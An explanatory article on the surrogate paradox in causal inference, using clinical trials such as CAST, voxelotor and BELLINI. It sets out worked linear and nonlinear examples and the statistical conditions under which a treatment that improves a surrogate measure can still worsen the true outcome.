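# The surrogate paradox: when improving a proxy worsens the true outcome

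## What the surrogate paradox is

In statistics and causal inference, the surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a stand-in measure that rises and falls with the outcome people care about, yet makes that outcome worse. Statisticians call the stand-in a surrogate; writers on AI usually call it a proxy. Because true outcomes such as death or disability can take years to observe, researchers measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour growth instead of length of life. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named the paradox. Its best-known case is a trial of heart drugs that failed in 1989.

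### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, called ventricular premature beats. By the 1980s, several large studies had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, but nobody had shown that suppressing them prevented deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for people with symptoms or with immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, but doctors also prescribed them widely for benign extra beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

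The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to test whether suppressing arrhythmias after a heart attack would reduce deaths. The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before randomisation, patients went through a titration phase in which they tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75 percent). The investigators randomly assigned only those 1,727 to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

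The run-in made the trial a favourable test of the surrogate, because everyone in the drug arm had already responded to the drug. The run-in cannot explain a difference between the arms, because patients were selected before randomisation, so the selection applied to both arms.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (relative risk 2.5, 95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug arm and 16 in the placebo arm. Other heart conditions killed 17 and 5, respectively. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were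 about equally common in both arms, so a doctor watching for those would have had no warning. The mechanism behind the extra deaths was still unknown when the final results were published.

Moricizine had looked harmless at the interim stage, and the investigators continued testing it alone in a second trial, CAST-II. They stopped that trial early too, because of excess cardiac deaths soon after treatment began (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

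Accounts of CAST often add that the drugs killed 50,000 Americans, a disputed estimate from Thomas Moore's 1995 book *Deadly Medicine*. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*, looked for the excess deaths in national statistics. Coronary death rates fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991, with no bump as sales of the drugs rose and fell, and they concluded that the data easily excluded an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. Their test is weaker at the low end of that range. Among some 245 million people, 6,000 deaths amount to between two and three per 100,000, against a coronary death rate of about 110, so the conclusion depends on assuming that the rate would otherwise have fallen in a perfectly straight line. The death counts from the trial itself don't depend on either calculation.

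### Treatments, surrogates and causal graphs

Let A be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, with S and Y scored so that higher is better. In CAST, A is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for those on placebo, S is how much the extra beats are suppressed, and Y is survival.

Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, but we can never observe both. A trial can estimate the average causal effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which is the mean of Y if everyone received the treatment minus the mean if no one did. Randomising A makes this possible because it makes treatment assignment independent of patients' health. The two arms then contain, on average, the same mix of patients, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the treatment's effect. In CAST's final figures, 91.7 percent of patients survived on the drugs and 96.5 percent on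 placebo, which gives an estimated average causal effect on survival of about −4.8 percentage points.

The same reasoning gives the effect of A on S. It does not give the effect of S on Y, because the trial did not randomise S. S arises after randomisation and depends on both the drug and the patient's other characteristics. Let U stand for the unmeasured causes that S and Y share, such as the extent of the damage to the heart. If patients with less damaged hearts respond better to the drug and also live longer, good values of S and Y will occur in the same people whether or not S affects Y. An association that arises from a common cause in this way is called confounding.

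In CAST, two of the drugs that suppressed patients' extra heartbeats more than doubled the death rate. Yet across the trial's two phases, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress suffered arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest at only 0.59 times the rate of patients whose beats were hard to suppress. They also had less history of heart failure and of earlier heart attacks, but adjusting for the recorded differences moved the ratio only to 0.66. Anyone who saw only this comparison would conclude that suppression protects people.

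A causal graph is a way of drawing such a situation. Each variable is a letter, and an arrow from one letter to another means that changing the first may change the second directly. A missing arrow is the bolder statement, since it rules such an influence out. The graph for CAST has these arrows:

- A → S → Y, the route doctors had in mind, from drug to suppression to survival.
- A → Y, a direct effect, meaning anything the drug does to survival other than by suppressing the beats.
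- U → S and U → Y, the common causes.

Randomisation means that only chance decides who gets the drug, so no arrow points into A. It does not remove the arrow from U to S, so S and Y can move together because U affects them both, as well as because S affects Y.

### Two versions of the paradox

Chen and colleagues define the paradox by three conditions that hold at once:

1. The treatment raises the surrogate on average: E[S(1)] − E[S(0)] > 0.
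2. The surrogate has a positive causal effect on the true outcome. If someone could reach in and raise S, changing nothing else, Y would rise on average.
3. The treatment lowers the true outcome on average: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] < 0.

In a 2013 paper on the same problem, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele kept the first and third conditions but changed the second to require only a positive association between S and Y, whatever its origin. Neither form of the second condition implies the other, because confounding can create an association where there is no effect and can also hide a real effect. The causal version is more surprising because even a surrogate that affects the outcome can mislead about the direction of the treatment's effect on that outcome. The association version describes the situation of most people choosing a surrogate, who usually have only an association to rely on.

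CAST fits VanderWeele's version, but it is harder to say whether it fits the causal one. The *Preliminary report* begins by acknowledging that premature beats predict sudden death and that no one knew whether treating them reduced the risk. The trial could not show what suppression alone would do, because the drugs may have had other effects on the heart. Maloney noted that another class of drugs, beta blockers, had improved survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppression. This hints that the extra beats were more a sign of danger than a cause of it.

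The result is called a paradox because one would expect a treatment A that raises the surrogate S to also raise the outcome Y when higher S goes with higher Y. This expectation fails when the treatment has a harmful direct effect on Y, when S and Y share causes, or when the treatment raises S in people who would not benefit from a higher S. The paradox concerns average effects, so a treatment that produces it may still help some patients.

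To address the paradox, Chen and colleagues defined a consistent surrogate as one for which the direction of the treatment's effect on S correctly gives the direction of its effect on Y. Even with a consistent surrogate, a large gain in S may go with a tiny gain in Y. Consistency also depends on the treatment. Statins lower cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Combined hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol too, but in a large randomised trial it raised the rate of cardiac events. Consistency therefore has to be checked again for each new kind of treatment.

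In a milder failure, the surrogate improves but the true outcome doesn't change. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced visible plaque in the brain. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes later results as showing no impact on patients' outcomes.

### What was new in 2007

CAST had already made reversal notorious by then, and in 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets had warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Their warning left open the possibility that a surrogate would be safe if it correlated strongly enough with the outcome.

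Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, used a graph of two straight lines to show that a marker can correlate perfectly with the outcome in each arm of a trial and still mislead. For example, suppose a lower marker is better, and each patient's eventual harm is exactly twice the marker in the control arm and exactly three times the marker in the treatment arm. The correlation within each arm is perfect, but if the treatment cuts the average marker from 10 to 8, average harm rises from 20 to 24. The correlation within each arm doesn't show whether the two arms lie on the same line.

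Baker and Kramer also gave a reason why the lines might differ. Some adenomas (benign growths in the bowel) can turn into cancer and others never will. If a drug mostly removes the harmless ones, patients have fewer adenomas, but each remaining adenoma is more dangerous on average. Whether cancer becomes rarer depends on which change is larger. They pointed to a trial of the drug finasteride in which the mix shifted this way. Fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of the cancers were high-grade.

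In their example the error disappears if the two lines coincide, which suggests requiring more of a surrogate than correlation. Statisticians had already proposed several stricter criteria. Chen and colleagues examined three of them, the statistical, the principal and the strong surrogate (the last requires the whole effect of A on Y to pass through S). Their new result was that a surrogate can meet any of these definitions and still give the wrong sign, even when S has a positive effect on Y. A surrogate could therefore pass the recognised tests without showing whether the treatment helps or harms.

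### Recent trials

Voxelotor, a drug for sickle cell disease, may be a recent example of the paradox. In this inherited disease, red blood cells become rigid and crescent-shaped, break down early and block small vessels, causing anaemia (too little haemoglobin) and attacks of severe pain. UCSF's *Patients with Sickle Cell Increase Healthy Blood Cells in New Drug Trial* (2019) reported that voxelotor reduced anaemia, which it called "a major risk factor for organ failure and early death". European regulators authorised the drug in 2022 to treat the anaemia.

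A later trial, HOPE Kids 2, gave voxelotor to 120 children and a placebo to 116. All of them had unusually fast blood flow in the brain, which in this disease goes with a higher risk of stroke. The results in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Phase 3, Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study of Voxelotor (GBT440)* (2025) show that both surrogates improved. Relative to placebo, the drug had slowed blood flow by 7.8 centimetres a second after 24 weeks and improved haemoglobin by 0.99 grams per decilitre after 48 weeks. But Pfizer's *Plain Language Clinical Study Summary* (2025) reports that eight children on voxelotor died, against two on placebo, and that 59 percent had pain crises, against 38 percent on placebo.

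There were only ten deaths, and a standard exact test on eight against two gives a p-value of about 0.10. The study doctors attributed none of the deaths to the drug. The evidence on pain crises is much stronger, with a p-value near 0.001, and pain crises matter to patients in their own right. In *Oxbryta* (the drug's brand name), the European Medicines Agency also considered a trial in patients with leg ulcers. One patient on the drug and none on placebo died in the first twelve weeks, and eight more patients died in the next twelve, when everyone was taking the drug. The drug's original main trial had shown no such difference between the arms. The agency could not explain the harm or find any group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed it, and it kept the drug off the market.

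The BELLINI trial shows how much such a verdict can depend on when the data are analysed. It tested adding venetoclax to standard drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with progression-free survival (the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies) as the surrogate for length of life. At an interim analysis, the FDA (2019) found that venetoclax had nearly doubled median progression-free survival, from 11.5 months to 22.4, but that 41 of 194 patients on the drug had died, against 11 of 97 on placebo. The hazard ratio for death was 2.03 (1.04 to 3.94), or about twice the death rate, which looked like a clear case of the surrogate paradox. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports the final analysis, after a median follow-up of nearly four years. The gain in progression-free survival had held up, but the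 hazard ratio for death had fallen to 1.19 (0.80 to 1.77), which is compatible with anything from a death rate a fifth lower on venetoclax to one about three quarters higher. Kumar and colleagues still advise against the drug for myeloma patients in general.

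## How the reversal arises and three questions that can rule it out

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, reduced the paradox to a few lines of algebra in his printed discussion of VanderWeele's 2013 article. In his model every effect is linear, so one more unit of S changes Y by the same amount in every patient and at every level of S. Written out, the model has two equations:

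- S = γA + e_S
- Y = αA + βS + e_Y

The treatment's effect on the surrogate S is γ, the surrogate's effect on the outcome Y is β, and the treatment's direct effect on the outcome is α. The terms e_S and e_Y stand for everything else that affects S and Y, respectively. When S and Y share other causes, the terms are correlated, and δ is the average rise in e_Y for each unit increase in e_S.

Substituting the equation for S into the equation for Y gives the treatment's total effect on Y, α + βγ. A is constant within one arm of a trial, so the slope of Y on S in that arm is β + δ, where β is the real effect of S and δ is the contribution from confounding. VanderWeele's version of the paradox occurs when γ and β + δ are both positive but α + βγ is negative.

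A drug can cause the reversal through a harmful direct effect. Suppose it raises S by one unit (γ = 1), each unit of S improves Y by half a unit (β = 0.5), and nothing confounds the two (δ = 0), but the drug is also toxic and directly lowers Y by 0.8 (α = −0.8). The slope of Y on S within each arm is 0.5, but the drug's total effect on Y is −0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.3.

Now suppose a drug has a slightly beneficial direct effect (α = 0.1) and again raises S by one unit. This time S itself is harmful (β = −0.3), but healthier patients tend to have higher S, and this confounding is strong (δ = 0.8). The slope within each arm is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, as before. The drug's effect on Y is 0.1 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.2.

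Anyone who knew only that S rose by one unit and that the slope was 0.5 would predict a gain of 0.5 for each drug. But a less toxic drug that raised S by the same amount would help patients in the first situation, while any drug that worked only by raising S would hurt them in the second. Only the toxic drug meets Chen and colleagues' causal definition of the paradox, which requires S to have a positive effect on Y.

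How much a direct effect undermines a surrogate depends on how that effect varies from drug to drug. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, contrasts a risk of lethal toxicity unrelated to the surrogate with one that grows in proportion to the benefit gained through the surrogate. In Pearl's notation, if α is fixed at −0.8 and β = 0.5, a drug does net good once it raises S by more than 1.6 units, and a larger gain in S still means a better outcome. If the toxicity instead grows with the gain in S (γ), say α = −0.8γ, the total effect is −0.3γ, so the drugs that improve the surrogate most do the most harm.

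### Reversal without a direct effect or confounding

The paradox can also arise from nonlinearity, which Pearl's model leaves out. In that model, if α and δ are both zero, the slope is β and the total effect is βγ, so a positive slope and a positive γ guarantee a positive effect on Y. But if the same increase in S raises Y more at some levels of S than at others, the average change in S no longer determines even the direction of the change in Y.

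VanderWeele showed this with a surrogate S that has three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and an outcome Y that is 1 if good and 0 if bad. The treatment raises the mean of S by 0.3 but lowers the mean of Y by 0.13, even though it has no direct effect on Y, and S and Y have no common cause. This table gives the probabilities that produce those changes.

| | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 | Mean of S | Mean of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
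| Chance of a good outcome at this level | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | | |
| Share of patients without treatment | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Share of patients with treatment | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.18 |

Higher S always goes with a better outcome, but the treatment gathers patients in the middle by emptying the bottom level and moving patients down from the top. Moving up one step from the bottom adds only 0.1 to the chance of a good outcome, while dropping one step from the top lowers it by 0.9. A hypothetical example is a cancer drug that turns many non-responders into partial responders but makes complete responses rarer.

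The mean of S does not reflect this because it weights both steps equally. If the levels are scored 0, 1 and 10 instead, the mean of S falls from 3.1 to 1.8, so the surrogate and the outcome both get worse and the paradox disappears. Rescoring changes only the numbers attached to the levels, not anything about the patients. Many surrogates are scales like this, where the order of the levels is meaningful but the spacing is a convention.

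VanderWeele's remedy was to look at the whole distribution of S. Distributional monotonicity holds when, for every value of U, S is at least as likely to exceed any given level with the treatment as without it. In the table, the chance of exceeding 0 rises from 0.4 to 0.9, but the chance of exceeding 1 (that is, of S = 2) drops from 0.3 to 0.1, so the condition fails. When it holds, the treatment cannot lower the mean of S under any scoring that keeps the levels in order, so the choice of scores can't create or conceal a reversal.

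When a surrogate has only two levels, the spacing between levels can't cause a reversal, but differences between patients still can. Suppose that in four fifths of patients a drug raises the chance of a good surrogate by 50 percentage points, and a good surrogate raises the chance of survival by 10 points. The drug then raises these patients' chance of survival by 5 points. In the remaining fifth, the drug lowers the chance of a good surrogate by 50 points, and a good surrogate raises the chance of survival by 60 points, so the drug lowers their chance of survival by 30 points. On average, the drug raises the chance of a good surrogate by 30 points and a good surrogate raises the chance of survival by 20 points, but the drug lowers the chance of survival by 2 points.

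The arithmetic behind this is that the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Write γ(U) for the drug's effect on S in patients of type U, and β(U) for the effect of S on Y in the same patients. If the drug acts only through a two-level S, its average effect on Y is

E[γ(U)β(U)] = E[γ(U)] × E[β(U)] + Cov(γ(U), β(U)).

The covariance is negative when the drug raises S least in the patients whose survival depends most on S. If it is negative enough, it outweighs the product of two positive averages. In the two-group example, the averages alone would give a gain of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 points of survival. Adding the covariance of −0.08 turns that gain into a loss of 2 points.

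S is a strong surrogate in that example, which in the statistician Steffen Lauritzen's definition means that it lies on every causal path from the treatment to the outcome, so a direct effect cannot explain the reversal. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prospective and retrospective causal inferences based on the potential outcome framework* that even experiments on both links would not rule out a reversal. One trial could randomise the drug and show that it raises S on average, and another could randomise S and show that it raises Y on average, yet the drug could still lower Y. This can happen because the signs of the two average effects do not determine the sign of the drug's average effect on Y, even if the effects chain together within each individual.

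### Conditions that guarantee the right direction

Chen and colleagues gave conditions under which a strong surrogate cannot mislead in this way. For every value of U, the mean of Y must not fall as S rises, and the treatment must shift S upwards in the sense of distributional monotonicity. The treatment then cannot lower the mean of Y. Unmeasured common causes may still exist, but they must not reverse the effect of S on Y, or the effect of the treatment on S, in any kind of patient.

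Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, replaced means with distributions for the outcome as well. Their version requires that, for every value of U, a higher S never makes Y less likely to exceed any given level. It supports the stronger conclusion that the treatment does not reduce the chance that Y exceeds any given level. For an outcome such as length of life, this rules out a treatment that raises the average by greatly extending a few lives while shortening most.

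Ju and Geng also found that several standard statistical models, including generalised linear models and Cox's proportional hazards model for survival times, fix the direction of the effect on Y even when they include unobserved confounders. But in their usual form, without interaction terms, these models give S an effect in the same direction for every type of patient. An analyst who adopts one is therefore assuming, without evidence, that the mismatch in the two-group example is absent.

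Both sets of conditions assume that the treatment has no direct effect on Y. VanderWeele's Proposition 3 drops this assumption. Let m(a, s, u) be the mean of Y among people with treatment a, surrogate level s and common causes u. In a randomised trial, where U contains all the common causes of S and Y, the treatment cannot lower the mean of Y if three things hold:

1. m(a, s, u) does not fall when a goes from 0 to 1, for any s and u. Any direct effect is harmless or helpful.
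2. m(a, s, u) does not fall as s rises, for any a and u.
3. Distributional monotonicity holds.

The proof relies on a lemma from *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) and works by changing one thing at a time.

For untreated people who share the same value u, the mean outcome is the average of m(0, s, u) over the values of S that they have without treatment. Replacing m(0, s, u) with m(1, s, u) while keeping those values of S the same cannot lower the average, because the direct effect does no harm at any level of S.

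Next, replace the untreated distribution of S with the treated one. If S takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, the average of m can be written as

m(1, 0, u) + [m(1, 1, u) − m(1, 0, u)] × P(S ≥ 1) + [m(1, 2, u) − m(1, 1, u)] × P(S ≥ 2) + …

Each bracket is the change in the expected outcome from one level of the surrogate to the next, and each probability is the share of people who reach at least the higher level. No bracket is negative, and under distributional monotonicity no probability goes down, so the sum cannot fall. For a continuous surrogate, integration by parts gives the same result.

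The last step is to average over u. Randomisation gives both arms the same mix of U, so an inequality that holds for each kind of patient also holds for the whole population.

The step-by-step sum shows why treatment lowers the mean of Y in the three-level example. Without treatment the mean is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.31, and with treatment it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Treatment more than doubles the share of patients who take the first step, which adds only 0.1 to expected Y, but it cuts by two thirds the share who take the second step, which adds 0.9.

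Distributional monotonicity requires the treatment to shift the distribution of S upward, but not to raise S in every patient. VanderWeele and Robins distinguish it from a stronger condition, under which the effect never goes in the opposite direction for any individual. Nobody can confirm the stronger condition from data, because we observe only one potential outcome for each patient. The proof needs only the distributional condition, which researchers could check if they measured every variable in the graph, including U.

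*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that do not involve U. Within each arm, patients with higher S must be more likely to exceed any given level of Y; treatment must make patients at least as likely to exceed any given level of S; and among patients with the same S, those in the treated arm must do better. The same step-by-step argument proves that these conditions are sufficient. A trial that measures both S and Y can estimate all the quantities involved.

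However, comparing patients with the same S mixes the direct effect with confounding. In Pearl's model, treated and untreated patients with equal S differ in mean Y by α − δγ. For the drug with the beneficial direct effect of 0.1, the difference is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The treated patients look much worse because the drug raised their S, so a treated patient with the same S as an untreated one was probably less healthy to begin with. The condition correctly indicates a problem with this drug, but the negative difference is due to confounding rather than toxicity.

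### Three questions to ask about a surrogate

VanderWeele turned his result round. If the treatment raises S, S and Y are positively associated, and the treatment nonetheless lowers Y, then at least one of three things must have gone wrong. Someone choosing a surrogate can therefore ask:

1. Could the treatment harm Y by a path that does not go through S?
2. Could common causes, and not an effect of S on Y, explain the association between them?
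3. Could the treatment raise S in different people from those in whom S matters?

Answering the question about other paths depends more on knowing the treatment than on knowing the surrogate. VanderWeele and Robins use smoking as an example of a cause with several routes to the same disease. High cholesterol narrows the arteries, but smoking can also cause blood clots, so judging smoking by its effect on cholesterol alone would miss the clots. One response is to measure more than one surrogate. Geng and colleagues give the example of AIDS drugs, which may reduce deaths both by lowering the amount of virus in the blood and by raising the count of CD4 immune cells. Neither measure captures both routes, so statisticians have extended the conditions to sets of surrogates.

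Confounding matters because the association between S and Y is often the only evidence that S improves Y. Proposition 3 allows S and Y to have common causes, but it requires that S not worsen Y at any value of those causes, which a raw association cannot establish. Randomising the treatment does not remove confounding between S and Y, and without randomisation the treatment's effects on both can be confounded too. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* applies VanderWeele's questions to retinal measurements used as surrogates for brain damage. The "treatment" in this case is a disease, which cannot be randomised, so confounding can distort every link in the graph. The paper recommends comparing causal graphs with and without direct paths from the disease to the outcome, and warns that statistical adjustment cannot replace experimental control.

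The question about different people also covers the three-level example, in which the treatment moved some patients up who stood to gain little and moved others down who stood to lose a lot. An average improvement in S doesn't show whether this happened. One would want to know whether S worsened in any group of patients or on any part of the scale, and whether S is especially important there.

Answering "no" to all three questions rules the paradox out, but a "yes" to one of them doesn't establish it, because the conditions are sufficient and not necessary, as Hsiao and colleagues stress. If the toxic drug in Pearl's model had a direct effect of −0.3 instead of −0.8, it would still violate the condition on direct effects, but its total effect on Y would be 0.2 and patients would benefit. Ju and Geng proved that their condition is "almost necessary", which roughly means that it can't be weakened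 much. Where it fails, some distribution of the unmeasured causes would produce the wrong direction, but the actual distribution may not.

Answering "no" to all three questions does not protect every patient either. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines an individual paradox, in which the treatment harms more people on the true outcome than on the surrogate. This can happen even when both averages improve. Anyone responsible for each patient, and not only for the average, needs a stricter standard than a consistent surrogate.

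### Disputes over the conditions

Pearl thought that a harmful direct effect large enough to cancel the benefit through S was unlikely in practice. VanderWeele replied with the arrhythmia drugs, whose excess deaths he attributed to such an effect. CAST supports his explanation but does not prove it. The run-in makes it hard to attribute the deaths to the drugs suppressing the beats in the wrong people. The remaining explanations are that the drugs caused harm by another path or that suppression itself was harmful, and the trial could not distinguish between them. Pearl's claim was about how common such effects are, and one case cannot settle that even if VanderWeele is right about these drugs. In a decision about a particular treatment, what is known about its other effects should count for more than either man's general expectation.

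The biostatistician Marshall Joffe raised a different objection, that the conditions are of little use for surrogates that do not cause Y. Many useful markers are of this kind, such as laboratory readings, which do not themselves make anyone ill. In Pearl's model such a surrogate has β = 0, so the treatment's whole effect on Y is α, however much S moves. Proposition 3 still applies, but it is uninformative, because assuming that the direct effect does no harm is then the same as assuming that the treatment does no harm.

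VanderWeele answered by separating three kinds of surrogate. A mediator lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome, and the conditions apply to it unchanged. A proxy-mediator is a measurement of something on that path, such as a viral load test, which measures the virus. The conditions then apply to the thing measured, provided that the measurement moves in the same direction. A proxy-mediator can therefore fail in an additional way, because a drug that interfered with the test could improve the reading while the virus multiplied. A prognostic surrogate predicts the outcome but is neither on the path nor a measurement of anything on it.

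With this distinction, Joffe's objection can be answered for proxy-mediators, but it largely holds for prognostic surrogates. A treatment can change a purely prognostic surrogate S and the outcome Y by unrelated routes, so how well S predicts Y in untreated patients doesn't establish a link between the two changes.

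## What data can and cannot show about a surrogate

Answering the three questions requires knowing how a treatment works. Analysts will want to know how far they can answer them from data instead, starting with a completed trial that measured both S and Y. Statisticians have four standard checks for such a trial. The three-level example passes all four, even though its treatment raises the mean of S and lowers the mean of Y by 0.13.

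### Four checks that miss the reversal

| Check | What it means | Three-level example |
|---|---|---|
| Prentice criteria | The treatment affects S and Y, S predicts Y, and among patients with the same S the treatment tells us nothing more about Y | Met: the chance of a good outcome at each level of S is the same in both arms |
| Proportion explained | 1 − (effect on Y after adjusting for S) ÷ (effect on Y without adjusting) | 1 − 0 ÷ (−0.13) = 100 percent |
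| Proportion mediated | The share of the treatment's effect on Y that travels along the causal path through S | 100 percent |
| Principal surrogacy | The treatment has no effect on Y among patients whose S would be the same with or without it | Met: nothing but S carries the effect |

In the oldest of these checks, Prentice (1989) proposed in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate should "yield a valid test of the null hypothesis" that the treatment makes no difference to the true outcome. This tests only whether the treatment affects Y, so a surrogate can pass whether Y rises or falls. The other three checks don't test the direction of the effect either. They measure how completely S accounts for the effect on Y, and in the example S accounts for all of it, including its harmful direction.

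The two proportions agree in the example because S and Y have no common cause. They differ when S and Y are confounded, as they are for the drug in Pearl's model whose surrogate was harmful but looked beneficial. The drug's total effect on Y was −0.2, and treated patients did worse by 0.7 than untreated patients with the same S, so the proportion explained is 1 − 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or −250 percent. The path through S contributes −0.3, so the proportion mediated is 150 percent. Although both are called proportions, either can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 percent.

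Confounding can also let a surrogate meet the Prentice criteria by accident. In Pearl's model, the difference between treated and untreated patients with equal S is α − δγ, which is zero when α = δγ. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal surrogacy in 2002 partly to avoid comparing different kinds of patient. Their criterion compares the same patients with and without treatment, but nobody can identify those patients, because each patient's S is observed only with treatment or only without it.

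Joffe also noticed that anyone who knows the exact relation between S and Y in the three-level example can predict the harm correctly. Applying the chance of a good outcome at each level of S to the treated patients' distribution of S gives their true, lower mean of Y. The relation need not be causal. When α = δγ in Pearl's model, the total effect α + βγ equals (β + δ)γ, which is the within-arm slope multiplied by the gain in S, so the slope predicts the effect correctly even though it is confounded.

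The reversal therefore misleads someone who knows only that S went up and that higher S goes with higher Y. This is common because the exact relation is usually estimated from another drug or population, and often only its direction seems safe to apply to the new case.

### Conditions on observed data

The conditions listed in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* do exclude the paradox, and without reference to the unmeasured causes U. An earlier set is weaker and so easier to meet. Write f(s, a) for the mean of Y among patients in arm a whose surrogate equals s. Wu, He and Geng (2011), in *Sufficient conditions for concluding surrogacy based on observed data*, required two things of this function:

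1. f(s, 1) or f(s, 0) does not fall as s rises. In at least one arm, patients with higher S do at least as well on average.
2. f(s, 1) ≥ f(s, 0) for every s. Among patients with the same S, those on the treatment do at least as well on average.

If the treatment also shifts S upwards, so that P(S > s | A = 1) ≥ P(S > s | A = 0) for every s, then it cannot lower the mean of Y in a randomised trial. The proof follows VanderWeele's proof of Proposition 3, with f in place of m and no averaging over U. If only the control curve rises, the same two steps work in the opposite order.

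In the three-level example, both numbered conditions hold, but the shift in S fails at the top level. A trial that recorded only S would have been enough to detect this failure.

Like VanderWeele's, these conditions are sufficient but not necessary to rule out the paradox. In 2020, Yunjian Yin and colleagues published conditions that come closer to being necessary, for surrogates and outcomes with two levels each. These conditions also involve only observed data, and when they hold, the paradox is absent. They are optimal in the sense that, whenever they fail, some set of causal relations would produce both the same data and the paradox. Ruling it out would then require outside knowledge or new measurements.

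Hsiao and Parast (2026) point out in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that all such tests require data on Y under the treatment, and that a randomised trial with those data already shows whether the treatment helped. The conditions being tested matter for the next study, in which nobody measures Y, and they protect that study only if they still hold there.

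### Safe averages and harmed individuals

A safe average effect can hide the individual paradox, which *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* defines exactly. Suppose the treatment worsens S in at most a share c₁ of people, and raising S worsens Y in at most a share c₂. The paradox occurs if the treatment worsens Y in a share greater than c₁ + c₂.

In one of the paper's constructed examples, the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never hurts anyone, so both shares are zero. The treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points on average, but it helps 26.5 percent of people and harms 23.5 percent. This example meets the Prentice criteria and the conditions of Wu and colleagues, and another with the same share harmed meets principal surrogacy. Of the criteria that *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* examines, only a strong surrogate with two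 levels rules out the problem without further assumptions. If the treatment affects Y only through S, it can harm a person only by worsening S or by improving S when a better S hurts that person, so the harmed share cannot exceed c₁ + c₂.

A trial can put bounds on the number of people a treatment harmed, but it cannot count them exactly. In CAST's final figures, 8.3 percent of patients died on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo. Sampling error aside, between 4.8 and 8.3 percent of patients given the drugs died because of them and would otherwise have survived the trial. The drugs may have saved nobody, or as many as 3.5 percent.

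Differences between patients also matter when doctors use a surrogate to decide whom to treat. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that a rule chosen to maximise S can harm Y even when S and Y are highly correlated. In one of its examples, the best rule for S treats nobody, although treating everybody would be best for Y.

When a treatment is in short supply, using S to choose who gets it can do worse than choosing at random, even if the treatment moves S and Y in the same direction in every kind of patient. Suppose patients fall into two equal groups, and there is only enough of a drug for half the patients. Treated patients in the first group would gain 2 units of S and 1 of Y, and those in the second would gain 1 unit of S and 10 of Y. Choosing by S gives the drug to the first group, for an average gain in Y of 0.5 across all patients. Choosing at random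 would give an average gain of 2.75, because the patients who gain less in S gain more in Y and some of them would be treated.

### Evidence from many trials

If several trials have measured both S and Y, an analyst can plot the treatment's effect on Y against its effect on S, with one point per trial. Statisticians distinguish individual-level surrogacy, an association between S and Y among patients, from trial-level surrogacy, in which the effect on S predicts the effect on Y across trials. Judging treatments by a surrogate requires trial-level surrogacy.

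The relationship between S and Y within trials can have the opposite sign to the relationship across trials. For example, several drugs might resemble Pearl's second drug but raise S by different amounts. Within every trial, patients with higher S do better, by 0.5 units of Y per unit of S. Across the trials, Y falls by 0.3 units for each extra unit by which a drug raises S, so a plot of the drugs' effects on Y against their effects on S slopes downwards. Confounding between S and Y does not bias this plot because each coordinate is a randomised comparison.

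It also captures direct effects that the drugs share. If the drugs all had the same toxicity, their trials would lie on a perfectly straight rising line, but drugs to the left of the point where the line crosses zero would still do net harm. One therefore has to check where the line lies as well as how closely the trials fit it.

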